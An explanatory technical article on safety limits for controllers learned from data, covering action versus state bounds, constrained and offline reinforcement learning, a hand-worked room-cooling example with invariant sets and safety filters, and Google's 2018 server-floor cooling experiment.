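# Fixed limits on actions and states as a safety mechanism for controllers learned from data

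## Learned controllers, fixed limits and batches of data

A learned controller is a program that sets the inputs of a physical system, such as a fan speed, a motor torque or a drug dose, using a rule fitted to data. Conventional controllers follow rules that engineers write and tune by hand. A learned rule may save energy or pick up patterns that no engineer wrote down, but its behavior in unfamiliar situations is hard to predict, so engineers add fixed limits. Some restrict the controller's actions, and others restrict the states the system may reach. These two kinds of limit differ considerably in how well they can be guaranteed, especially when the rule is learned from a fixed set of past records.

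Most of the methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions lead to good results over time. The example of cooling a server room is enough to explain its vocabulary.

### The server room as a control problem

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a large server floor where air handling units blow cooled air into the aisles between the racks. Each unit has a fan that moves the air and a valve that admits chilled water. The action is the fan and valve settings, and the state is the temperatures and air pressures that sensors measure along the racks. The servers' power use and the temperature of the arriving water also affect the room, but the controller cannot change them. Control engineers call these disturbances.

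A policy $\pi$ maps the state to an action, $a_t = \pi(s_t)$, at each time step $t$. Some policies give a probability for each action instead. The reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ scores each step with a number, such as the negative of the energy used. Process engineers often minimise a cost instead, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

Rewards look only one step ahead. Slowing the fan saves energy now, but the room warms up and the fan may have to run harder an hour later. The value function covers both effects. For a state $s$ and an action $a$ it gives the expected total of all rewards to come, if the controller takes $a$ now and follows the policy $\pi$ afterwards:

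$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an accurate estimate of a value function makes it easy to recover a near-optimal policy, by choosing the action with the highest value in each state. This depends heavily on the estimate being accurate. The setting is a Markov decision process, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness.

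Learned policies usually work alongside older control equipment. A setpoint is a target for a measured quantity, such as a temperature of 24 °C, that a simpler controller tracks. Model-predictive control uses a model of the system to plan a sequence of actions at every step, but carries out only the first. A fallback controller is a conventional controller that takes over when the learned policy has no acceptable action or breaks a limit. In the commercial-building trials that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews, the fallback is the building's existing control sequence.

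### Limits on actions and limits on states

Let $a_t$ be the fan speed in percent and $T_t$ the air temperature in front of the servers. An operator might impose three limits:

- an action bound, $30 \le a_t \le 70$;
- a rate limit, $|a_t - a_{t-1}| \le 5$, since large jumps may wear out the hardware;
- a state bound, $T_t \le 27$ °C.

The action bound and the rate limit involve only numbers that the controller produces. One line of code enforces the bound by sending $\min(70, \max(30, a))$ to the fan, where $a$ is the speed the policy proposes. A similar line enforces the rate limit, because the program stores its previous command. Both limits hold however bad the policy is, even if it is a network with random weights.

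However, the guarantee covers only the command. A valve can still jam, and when the action is a setpoint, limiting it does not limit the quantity being controlled. For example, water may arrive at 12 °C even if the controller never sets the target above 10 °C.

The controller can't enforce the temperature limit by clipping, because the next temperature depends on the current one, the fan speed and the disturbances, $T_{t+1} = f(T_t, a_t, d_t)$. It can only choose actions that keep $f$ below 27, which requires some knowledge of $f$ and acting early enough. At 26.9 °C with every server busy, there may be no permitted fan speed that keeps the temperature below the limit. The action bound can itself cause this problem, since a ceiling of 70% rules out the extra airflow that would have kept the room cool. Control theorists therefore look for an invariant set, a set of states from which some allowed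 action always keeps the system inside the set.

Real plants have limits on both states and actions. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists temperature and humidity thresholds for a data centre and operating limits for its equipment, such as cooling capacity.

### Hard and soft constraints

An inequality does not specify how often it has to hold. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the usual distinction between hard constraints, which permit no violation at any time step, and soft constraints, which have to hold only in expectation over a whole run. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, add that a limit may have to hold while the policy is still learning or only once it is in service. They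 write that chemical plants and similar processes typically need hard limits in both phases. Standard methods mostly provide soft limits for the finished policy.

The framework behind those methods is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost $c$ that measures violations, and it caps the expected total of that cost at some allowance $l$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t)\Big] \le l.$$

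In the server room, $c$ could be the number of degrees above the limit, $\max(T_t - 27,\, 0)$. Suppose that a run is one day of five-minute steps, there is no discounting, and the operator sets $l = 2$. A policy keeps the room below 27 °C on ninety-nine days and on the hundredth lets it sit at 37 °C for twenty steps, or an hour and forty minutes. The cost of that day is 200 and the average over the hundred days is 2, so the policy satisfies the constraint. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) makes the general point that even an optimal policy can meet the constraint while individual runs violate the limit, because the constraint aggregates over starting states and runs.

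The formulation is popular because algorithms can estimate an average from samples. Bloor and colleagues note that expected totals suit such methods well, but judge these totals typically insufficient for most engineering systems. Commonly, the learner maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and $\lambda$ increases for as long as the average cost exceeds $l$. According to Xu and colleagues, a policy trained this way satisfies the constraint only asymptotically, with no guarantee during training. A fixed penalty in the reward is simpler, but Bloor and colleagues point out that the right size of penalty is hard to find and that even a well-chosen one does not ensure strict compliance.

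Some designers instead require a high probability of safety. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes this chance constraint as a requirement that the state stay in the safe set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. Other versions, including the general problem that Bloor and colleagues write down, set a probability for each step, which is a weaker requirement at the same probability. If the steps were independent, a 99% chance of safety at each of the 288 five-minute steps in a day would leave only about a 5.5% chance of a day without any violation. Hot steps in a room come in clusters, so the true figure would be higher, but it could still be far below 99%.

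Setting $l = 0$ rules out violations in theory, because the cost is never negative and its expected total must then be zero. In practice it works badly, as Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. A learned estimate of the cost contains errors and is hardly ever exactly zero, so very few policies pass. From some states, such as the room at 26.9 °C under full load, no policy can meet the limit, so the problem has no solution there.

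### Where the data come from

In ordinary, or online, reinforcement learning, the learner repeatedly acts on the live system using its current policy, records what happens and updates the policy. Mistakes made by early versions of the policy therefore affect real equipment. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) gives the example of data-centre cooling, where a poor policy can overheat devices and interrupt critical services, and where the risk is highest early in exploration.

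A more cautious operator can retrain on a growing log. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how logs from the old controller train the first policy, logs from the first policy train the second, and so on. Updates are infrequent and the batches are large; the experiments in *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) use a few cycles, each with a large new dataset. Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024), who work on this regime at Siemens, observe in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* that every deployment in an industrial system produces new records anyway. They propose steering each deployed policy towards informative data while keeping it within what the existing data support.

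In the third regime, the learner has only a fixed batch of records, each holding a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The behaviour policy is the controller or the people whose decisions produced the records. Learning from such a batch alone is called offline reinforcement learning. Nobody tests the new policy on the system until training is over. This regime is easy to confuse with learning from a growing log, because many algorithms can learn from another policy's data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, found that most modern algorithms of this type rely on a growing log and can fail when it stops growing.

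Hospitals often have only a fixed batch of data because they cannot let a half-trained policy treat patients. Levine and colleagues remark that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained one do so. The batch consists of treatment histories, in which the actions are physicians' decisions.

Training a controller by trial and error on an industrial plant is financially risky and slow. Zhang and colleagues report that nearly 20% of high-impact data-centre incidents cost more than $1 million each, while their own learned system saved up to 4.09% of energy compared with conventional control. An operator whose rule-based cooling has worked for years has little reason to let a program experiment with it. Controllers in these plants act at intervals of minutes, and one decision every five minutes yields about 105,000 steps a year. Fujimoto and colleagues trained an agent for a million steps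 on a simulated one-legged robot. At that rate, the same number of steps in a server room would take nine and a half years.

### What a narrow batch leaves out

A well-run plant's records are narrow because its controllers hold temperatures near their setpoints and the same few combinations of state and action recur. The combinations that a batch of data contains or closely resembles are called its support. A log with no overheated hours, for example, contains no direct evidence of how a server room behaves at 28 °C. Lazic and colleagues judged the historical data from the existing controllers on their server floor too poor to learn the dynamics from, because those controllers had kept the system in a steady state.

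The problem arises when the learner estimates the value of an action outside the support. Suppose the fan in the log always ran between 50% and 60% when the servers were busy. Slower speeds in that range were cheaper, so a network fitted to those records may extend the trend and assign a high value to 30% under full load, and nothing in the batch contradicts that estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error. They note that it can be an overestimate or an underestimate, but a learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value will tend to pick the overestimates. Online, the policy would try the slow fan, the room would heat up and the estimate would fall, but a learner with a fixed batch gets no new data to correct it.

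Estimates of safety have the same fault. To check a soft constraint without running the policy, the learner has to estimate the policy's expected violations from data collected under another policy, which is called off-policy evaluation. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, identify this as a main difference from ordinary supervised learning, where one can pass the training data through the model and check the result. If the estimate of violations is too low for an unfamiliar action, that action appears both effective and safe.

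Levine and colleagues stress that a learner must act differently from the data to improve on the old controller, so it cannot avoid all these problems by staying with what the records show. Even small differences can add up. They cite a bound for a favourable case, in which the batch labels every recorded state with the best action. If a policy trained on those labels errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like the recorded ones, the best available bound on its expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps is $C + H^2\epsilon$, where $C$ is a constant. If the learner can also gather labelled states while running its own policy, the bound is $C + H\epsilon$. For a day of 288 steps and $\epsilon = 0.001$, $H\epsilon$ is about 0.3 and $H^2\epsilon$ is about 83. The second figure is so large because one mistake can carry the system into states that the batch does not cover, where the small error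 rate no longer applies. These bounds describe worst cases, and a controller would make far fewer mistakes than the bound allows in a room that drifts back to its usual temperature after a bad decision.

Those are also the states where a temperature limit matters most. Anyone assessing a learned controller with fixed limits therefore has to ask which limits hold by construction, which hold only if a learned model is right, and how training on a narrow batch of data affects that model.

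## A cooled room worked by hand

A room with one temperature and one cooling unit is small enough to check with pencil and paper. Let $T_t$ be its temperature in °C at step $t$, $a_t$ the cooling command, from 0 (off) to 1 (full), and $d_t$ the heat load, the number of degrees by which the servers warm the room in that step. The room follows

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + d_t - 2a_t, \qquad 0.5 \le d_t \le 1.5,$$

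and its temperature must not exceed 27 °C. The controller reads the temperature before it chooses $a_t$ but does not know the coming load, so it has to allow for 1.5. Below, "peak load" means that the load is 1.5 at every step. A real room also loses heat through its walls and responds with a delay, which this model ignores.

### Cooling within its historical range

Suppose the old controller always kept cooling between 0.3 and 0.7, and the operator clips the learned policy's output to the same range at every step. This is a natural precaution because the records cover those settings and the equipment has run at them for years.

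At peak load, the strongest permitted cooling removes 1.4 of the 1.5 degrees that the servers add per step, so the room warms by at least 0.1 degree per step whatever the policy does. With maximum cooling, a room that starts at 26 °C reaches 27.0 °C at step 10 and 27.1 °C at step 11, exceeding the state bound even though the controller has stayed within its action bound throughout.

Starting from a cooler room only delays the violation. A policy can respect the limit for $k$ steps only if the room starts at or below $27 - 0.1k$. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, call such a collection of states a $k$-step robust constraint-admissible set. They build each set from the one before it. A state belongs to the $(k+1)$-step set if it is within the limits and some permitted action leads from it into the $k$-step set under every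 possible disturbance. In this room, each extra step lowers the highest admissible temperature by 0.1, so no starting temperature is low enough to keep the room within the limit forever.

Trodden and colleagues also derive formulas for how large a disturbance must be before no controller can keep a system within its limits. For a system that stays where it is when heating and cooling balance, as this room does, the test is whether the control can offset the full variation in the disturbance. The load varies by 0.5 on either side of its midpoint of 1. Cooling between 0.3 and 0.7 removes between 0.6 and 1.4 degrees, which offsets a variation of only 0.4 on either side, so no control law can keep the temperature within bounds indefinitely. The theorem assumes both a lower and an upper limit on the state, so it applies to the room only after the operator adds a floor, such as 18 °C. With the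 ceiling alone, the step-by-step sum above is sufficient proof.

The operator can fix the problem by allowing more cooling or limiting the heat from the servers. Raising the upper limit on cooling from 0.7 to 0.75 would be enough, since 0.75 removes exactly 1.5 degrees. Capping the server load at 1.4 would also work. The old records may not show that one of these changes is necessary, because the old controller may never have run through a long period at peak load.

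### The full range and an invariant set

Now let cooling take any value from 0 to 1. The next temperature is at most $T_t + 1.5 - 2a_t$, and requiring this to be no more than 27 gives a one-step rule:

$$a_t \ge \frac{T_t + 1.5 - 27}{2}.$$

At 25.5 °C or below, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any amount of cooling satisfies the rule. At 26 °C the rule requires 0.25, and at 27 °C it requires 0.75, which the unit can deliver. So at every temperature up to 27 °C, some permitted action keeps the next temperature at or below 27 °C, and the same argument applies to the next step.

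This makes the temperatures up to 27 °C an invariant set. The full name for a set $S$ of this kind is a robust control invariant set, and the definition is

$$\text{for every } T \in S \text{ there is an } a \in [0,1] \text{ such that } T + d - 2a \in S \text{ for every } d \in [0.5, 1.5].$$

The order of the phrases matters because the controller must pick one action that works for every load. Kerrigan (2000), in *Robust constraint satisfaction*, states that a system can satisfy its constraints for all time if and only if it starts inside an invariant set. With cooling between 0.3 and 0.7, the room has no such set, so the choice of policy made no difference.

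*Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) gives the general result that a set invariant for some range of inputs and disturbances stays invariant when the range of inputs grows or the range of disturbances shrinks.

The invariant set usually does not contain every temperature the limit allows. *SafeSpace* (2026) notes that a problem's constraint set is generally not control invariant. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives an example in which the state leaves the safe set under every permitted input. Its remedy is to look for an inner safe set, a smaller set that some controller can keep invariant with the permitted inputs.

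The one-step rule becomes a safety filter if the program sends the unit the larger of the policy's proposal and the required minimum. If a policy always proposes zero cooling and the room starts at 24 °C under peak load, the filter lets the first two proposals through, and the temperature rises to 25.5 °C and then to 27.0 °C. From then on the filter replaces each zero with 0.75, which keeps the room at exactly 27 °C. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which a filter can pick the safe action closest to the proposed one, regardless of which policy proposed it.

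Many filters use a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the room, $b(T) = 27 - T$ will do. The filter then requires

$$b(T_{t+1}) \ge b(T_t) - \alpha(b(T_t)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$ and $\alpha(r) \le r$. Choosing $\alpha(r) = r$ gives back the one-step rule. With $\alpha(r) = r/2$, the room may use up at most half of the remaining gap in one step. The filter then starts to intervene above 24 °C instead of 25.5 °C, and at 26 °C it requires cooling of 0.5 instead of 0.25. Both versions keep the limit, and the second brakes earlier.

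With one temperature, the invariant set is easy to find by inspection. For larger systems, Schoellig and colleagues describe Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which approximates the largest invariant set on a grid of states. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With a hundred grid points per variable, a system with ten variables needs $10^{20}$ points. A barrier function takes less computation, but it usually certifies only part of the largest set and is hard to construct for nonlinear systems.

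Barrier conditions learned from data also may not be valid, because existing learning methods do not account for input limits, as Brunke, Zhou and Che (2023) point out in *Optimized Control Invariance Conditions for Uncertain Input-Constrained Nonlinear Control Systems*. In the room, a filter using such a condition could request 0.75 at 27 °C from a cooling unit whose maximum is 0.7.

### A limit on how fast cooling can change

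Suppose now that cooling may change by at most 0.1 per step, to protect the valve. The last command was 0.3 and the load is at its peak. The fastest response is 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.8. At the first four of these settings the servers still add more heat than the unit removes, and the room gains

$$0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.6 \text{ degrees}$$

before the temperature starts to fall. The room is therefore safe only if it starts at 25.4 °C or below.

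At 26 °C after a command of 0.3, the room is within its limit and the one-step rule requires cooling of only 0.25. But if peak load continues, the room reaches 26.7 °C and then 27.2 °C even with the fastest response. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, call a state unrecoverable if no sequence of future actions can prevent an eventual violation. Persistent safety is their term for the stronger property of not being in such a state.

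The highest safe temperature now depends on the last command:

| Last cooling command | Highest safe temperature (°C) |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | 22.1 |
| 0.1 | 23.4 |
| 0.2 | 24.5 |
| 0.3 | 25.4 |
| 0.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.5 | 26.6 |
| 0.6 | 26.9 |
| 0.7 or more | 27.0 |

The invariant set therefore consists of pairs of a temperature and a last command. A policy that receives only the temperature can't distinguish a safe 26 °C from an unsafe one, so engineers add the last command to the state and treat the change in cooling as the action. *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023) uses the continuous-time version, in which the controller sets the input's rate of change, and describes it as a known trick.

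The one-step rule also fails as a filter. Suppose the room is at 25.4 °C and the last command was 0.3, a state that is just safe. If the policy proposes 0.3 again, the rule allows it, and at peak load the room reaches 26.3 °C. The rule then requires at least 0.4, which is the most the rate limit permits, and the room reaches 27.0 °C. Now the rule requires at least 0.75 but the rate limit permits at most 0.5, so no action satisfies both, and the temperature rises to 27.5 °C.

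This filter lacks recursive feasibility. A controller that has to find an action satisfying all its constraints at every step is recursively feasible if finding one at any step guarantees that one will exist at every later step. Without this property, a controller can satisfy every constraint for hours and then reach a state in which no action satisfies them all.

A predictive safety filter can provide the guarantee by planning several steps ahead and requiring the plan to end in a known invariant set. For the room, a suitable final set is any temperature up to 27 °C with a last command of at least 0.65, because the next command can then reach 0.75. Starting from a command of 0.3, the plan needs four steps to reach this set. The final condition is necessary because a filter that planned only three steps without it would accept a start at 25.5 °C. Gains of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 °C would bring the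 room to exactly 27.0 °C, and the fourth step would then take it to 27.1 °C.

Such a filter always finds another plan because, at the next step, the rest of the old plan is still available and the invariant set guarantees one more safe action to add at the end. A load lower than the plan assumed only makes the room cooler. *Adaptive MPC for Constrained Trajectory Tracking of Uncertain LTI System* (2026) uses the same kind of proof for a predictive controller with limits on how fast the input may change, so there too the previous input affects which inputs are available next.

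A filter may still have no plan that keeps the room within its limits, for example if someone switches it on when the room is already at 26 °C and the last command was 0.3. The program must still send a command. Schoellig and colleagues describe a common solution, which allows a violation but penalises its size. In convex problems, a large enough linear penalty gives the same answer as the hard constraint whenever that constraint can be met, and permits violations only when it can't. In this example, the lowest peak any controller can guarantee is 27.6 °C.

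### An error in the learned effect of cooling

All of these rules rely on the number 2, the effect of full cooling in degrees per step. Drop the rate limit again, and suppose that a model fitted to data puts the effect at 3. The one-step rule becomes

$$a_t \ge \frac{T_t + 1.5 - 27}{3}.$$

At 27 °C the rule requires only 0.5. The model predicts the room will stay at 27 °C, but at peak load the real room warms to $27 + 1.5 - 1.0 = 27.5$ °C. If the filter keeps applying only the required minimum, the temperature rises to 27.67 °C and eventually settles at 27.75 °C, where the rule requires the 0.75 that balances the load. Underestimating the cooling effect would be harmless here. With a learned effect of 1.6, the rule requires about 0.94 at 27 °C and the room cools to about 26.6 °C.

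So the filter should use the lowest plausible effect instead of the best estimate. Suppose the engineer can show that the true effect lies between 1.6 and 4.4, a range centred on the estimate of 3. Dividing by 1.6 restores the guarantee for every effect in that range, including the true value of 2. But it also makes part of the permitted temperature range unavailable. Under steady peak load, a policy that cools as little as the filter allows now settles at 26.7 °C, whereas with the true model it could have stayed at 27 °C.

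The margin restricts the controller more when the rate limit also applies. With an effect of 1.6, a room whose last command was 0.3 could warm by 2.76 degrees before cooling caught up, so the filter would have to treat any temperature above 24.24 °C as unsafe. With the true effect, the threshold was 25.4 °C. If the lowest plausible effect is below 1.5, the filter cannot guarantee safety, with or without a rate limit, because full cooling would remove less than the peak load in the worst case. The model then has no invariant set, even though a controller could easily keep the real room within its limits.

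A more general method treats model error as an extra disturbance. Schoellig and colleagues show how to do this for linear systems by adding the largest possible prediction error to the ordinary disturbances and tightening the constraints to match. In the room, full cooling may lower the temperature by 1.4 degrees less than estimated, so the prediction could be 1.4 degrees too low. The filter would then keep the predicted temperature below $27 - 1.4 = 25.6$ °C. This is safe but more cautious than the direct rule of dividing by 1.6, because it applies the error for full cooling even when cooling is low. It requires cooling above 24.1 °C, whereas the direct rule requires it only above 25.5 °C.

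Schoellig and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a car that has to cross unfamiliar hills under a speed limit. Its controller learns the terrain from data and keeps the predicted speed below the limit by a chosen number of standard deviations. With no margin, the car exceeded the limit. A margin of two standard deviations reduced the violations, but the controller performed worse. Adding measurements from a stretch of terrain missing from the data recovered some of that performance at the same margin, without violations.

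A margin is reliable only if the true value lies inside it. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains several neural networks on records from a safe but low-performing controller, and accepts an action only if the plan satisfies the constraints under every network. Gronauer and colleagues found far fewer violations than with comparable learning methods, and none once they also supplied a rough model of the system. Their guarantee assumes that the networks' predictions capture what the real system does. They call this assumption very strong, because a learned model can be a good approximation only where there are data. Several networks trained on the same narrow records may also agree and all be wrong.

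### Records with only one cooling setting

Sometimes the records give no usable range for the effect at all. Imagine a batch from a room that always ran with cooling at 0.5, under a constant load that nobody measured. The temperatures read 22.0, 22.5, 23.0, 23.5 and so on. The learner wants to find the load $d$ and the effect of cooling $b$, but every record gives the same equation:

$$d - 0.5\,b = 0.5.$$

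One equation cannot determine two unknowns. These three models all fit the batch without error:

| Load $d$ | Effect $b$ | Predicted change at cooling 0 | At cooling 0.5 | At cooling 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2.0 | 3 | +2.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

The middle row is the true model, and the top row is a model in which cooling does nothing. A million more records at the same setting would not separate the three models, and neither would a test on held-out records, since all three would pass perfectly. Even knowing that the load lies between 0.5 and 1.5 would not rule out the top row.

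A learner that adopted the top row and was set to save energy would switch the cooling off. At 26.5 °C it would predict a rise to 27.0 °C, but the room would reach 28.0 °C. A worst-case filter does no better, because it must allow for the possibility that cooling has no effect. It can then guarantee only that the temperature rises by no more than 0.5 degree per step, and a rise at that rate would eventually exceed any temperature limit.

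The same failure appears in the algebra of least squares, the standard way to fit such a model. Schoellig and colleagues give the formula, which requires the inverse of a matrix built from the recorded inputs. Here the learner fits the temperature change to a constant and the cooling command, and for $N$ records the matrix is

$$N\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.25 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix has determinant $N^2(0.25 - 0.25) = 0$, so it has no inverse. Control theorists avoid this by requiring persistent excitation, which means that the inputs vary enough over time. Schoellig and colleagues note that safety constraints may prevent engineers from varying a real system's inputs freely, and that persistent excitation is sufficient but not always necessary for data-driven control.

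One different action is enough to measure the effect of cooling in this room. If the controller raises cooling from 0.5 to 0.6 for one step while the load stays constant, the temperature rises by 0.3 °C instead of 0.5 °C. The extra 0.1 of cooling reduces the rise by 0.2 °C, so the effect is 2 °C per unit of cooling. The experiment is safe at 24 °C because the room can't warm by more than 1.5 °C in one step.

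Real measurements are noisy, so it also matters how much the cooling setting varies. Suppose each recorded change has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 degree. With 100 records, half at cooling 0.4 and half at 0.6, the estimated effect has a standard deviation of 0.2. Subtracting two standard deviations from an estimate of 2 gives 1.6, the lower limit used earlier. If the settings are 0.49 and 0.51 instead, the standard deviation is 2, and zero is within two standard deviations of the estimate. The learner would need 10,000 records at those settings to match the original precision.

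Even records with widely varying cooling can mislead a learner if the old controller kept the temperature steady. Suppose it matched cooling to the load exactly, using 0.3 when the load was 0.6 and 0.7 when the load was 1.4. The temperature would never change, even as cooling varied over its whole historical range. Without load measurements, a learner would again estimate that cooling has no effect. It needs either a record of the load or some changes in cooling that do not follow the load. Lazic and colleagues faced a similar lack of informative records on their server floor.

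Outside knowledge can fill part of the gap. Physics implies that cooling does not heat the room, and a manufacturer's data sheet might give a minimum cooling effect. Schoellig and colleagues show the benefit and the risk of using such knowledge by fitting models to a wavy terrain profile with a stretch of measurements missing. A model with the right kind of waves built in predicted the missing stretch well, but models with the wrong structure could give wrong predictions with high confidence.

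### What each bound secured

In every case below, clipping keeps the command within its range. The temperature guarantees also assume an accurate thermometer and a unit that carries out its commands.

| Arrangement | Result for the 27 °C limit | Assumptions needed to keep the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling from 0.3 to 0.7 | Broken at step 11 from 26 °C at peak load | Load never above 1.4 |
| Cooling from 0 to 1, with the one-step rule | Kept from any start up to 27 °C | Load at most 1.5; effect at least 2 |
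| The same range, with changes of at most 0.1 and a planning filter | Kept if the start is safe for the last command, such as 25.4 °C after 0.3 | Load at most 1.5; effect at least 2 |
| One-step rule with a learned effect of 3 | Broken: 27.5 °C after one step at peak load | Effect at least 3, which is false here |
| One-step rule with a worst-case effect of 1.6 | Kept, with the room up to 0.3 °C cooler than necessary | Load at most 1.5; effect at least 1.6 |
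| Model learned from cooling at 0.5 only | No guarantee | A minimum effect, from an experiment or outside knowledge |

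## Google's server floor: exploring inside a fixed range

In the manually controlled room, one deliberate change in cooling was enough to measure its effect. Lazic and colleagues tried the same idea on a working Google server floor, in an early field test of learning within fixed limits on actions. For three hours, a program varied the fans and valves at random within a fixed range and fitted a model to the results. A controller then used that model to control the cooling. The results date from 2018, but few later field trials compare exploratory data with routine records as directly.

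### The floor and its old controllers

The floor has many dozens of the air handling units described earlier, and a chiller plant supplies their cold water. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes Google's separate learned system for controlling the plant. The server racks stand between cold aisles, which receive the cooled air, and hot aisles, which collect the exhaust.

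The two most important measurements are the temperature in the cold aisles and the air pressure. The temperature has an upper limit because heat slows the servers and can damage them. The pressure must be lower in the hot aisles than in the cold ones, so that cool air flows over the servers and their own fans do less work. Lazic and colleagues wanted to run close to the upper limits on temperature and pressure without exceeding them, using as little fan power and water as possible.

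Until then, each unit had its own PID controller, a feedback loop that adjusts a command according to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The controllers regulated nearby air pressure and kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. They did not directly control temperatures along the cold aisles, because these respond slowly and depend on several units. The controllers also worked independently, so some units could be nearly idle while others ran at full capacity. A supervisory program readjusted the controllers to spread the work.

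### The same bounds in exploration and planning

The learner started with a model that predicted no change in any reading. Every 30 seconds it gave each fan and valve a new command:

$$u_i[t+1] = \max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u_i[t] + v_i)\big), \qquad v_i \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta).$$

Here $u_i[t]$ is the current command for unit $i$, $\Delta$ is the largest change allowed in one step, and $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ are the ends of a range based on historical data. Fans and valves have separate values of $\Delta$, $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$. The new command always satisfies both the step limit and the range limit, because the old command is already inside the range and clipping the new one to that range can only bring it closer to the old one. Where no historical data exists, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a conservative range and widening it gradually.

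The paper does not give the actual limits. If, for example, a fan could run between 30% and 70% and change by at most 5 points per step, a random walk would typically drift about 20 points in 24 minutes, ignoring the ends of the range. In three hours it would cover the range several times, and many of the swings would be slow enough for the air temperature to follow.

The model predicts each reading as a weighted sum of the last five readings and commands nearby, plus the latest server power and water temperature. Units in similar positions share weights, so records from one unit help fit the model for the others. This matters because three hours contain only 360 time steps.

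Once the model was ready, the controller used it for model-predictive control. At each step it chose future commands to minimise

$$\sum_{\tau}\sum_i\Big[\sum_s q_s\big(x_i^s[\tau]-x_{\text{target}}^s\big)^2+\sum_c r_c\big(u_i^c[\tau]-u_{\min}^c\big)^2\Big],$$

where $x_i^s$ is a predicted temperature or pressure, $u_i^c$ is a fan or valve command, and $q_s$ and $r_c$ are weights. A plan contained about 1,200 commands. The range and rate limit from exploration applied to every planned command. To enforce them, the program computed each command by adding $\Delta\tanh(z)$ to the previous one and clipping the result, and it let the optimiser choose $z$ freely. Since $\tanh(z)$ always lies between −1 and 1, no choice of $z$ could produce a forbidden command.

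The temperatures and pressures had no such protection:

| Quantity | During exploration | During planning |
|---|---|---|
| Fan speed and valve opening | Fixed range | Same fixed range |
| Change in either per step | Fixed maximum | Same fixed maximum |
| Cold-aisle temperature and air pressure | No limit in the rule | Squared distance from a target |
| Server power and incoming water temperature | Outside the controller's control | Assumed to stay constant |

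So the controller bounded its commands and only steered the temperatures. A similar cost function in the hand-worked room shows the difference between bounding and steering. Cooling can range from 0.3 to 0.7, and the controller plans one step ahead, minimising $(T_{t+1}-26)^2+(a_t-0.3)^2$. Starting from 26 °C, the room settles at 26.1 °C under a steady load of 1.0 and at 26.2 °C under a load of 1.4, because minimising this function trades a slightly warmer room for less cooling. At a load of 1.5, the room eventually passes 27 °C, as it would under any policy with the same action bound. The planning problem still has a solution at every step because it constrains only the commands and doesn't include the 27 °C limit.

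A target set well below the true limit leaves room for such errors. The room needed depends on how accurate the model is and how quickly conditions change.

### Three hours of exploration against a week of records

Lazic and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to three sets of data and let each model run the floor for about a day:

- three hours of the random walk;
- a week of records from the old PID controllers, 56 times as much data;
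- three hours under a controller that always chose the best action according to its current model, within a safe range, and never explored.

Server loads were similar in the three tests, but the incoming water was warmer in the third. To make the costs comparable, the team kept only data with the temperature within 0.25 °C of its target and the pressure close to its target. They grouped this data by water temperature and server load. The costs below combine fan power and water use, in the units of the planning objective.

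| Conditions | Random exploration | Historical records | Controller that did not explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water up to 20.5 °C, load up to 70% of maximum | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| Warmer water, load up to 70% | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| Water up to 20.5 °C, load above 70% | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| Warmer water, load above 70% | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| All conditions | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |
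| Share of data near both targets | 85.8% | 77.2% | 87.9% |

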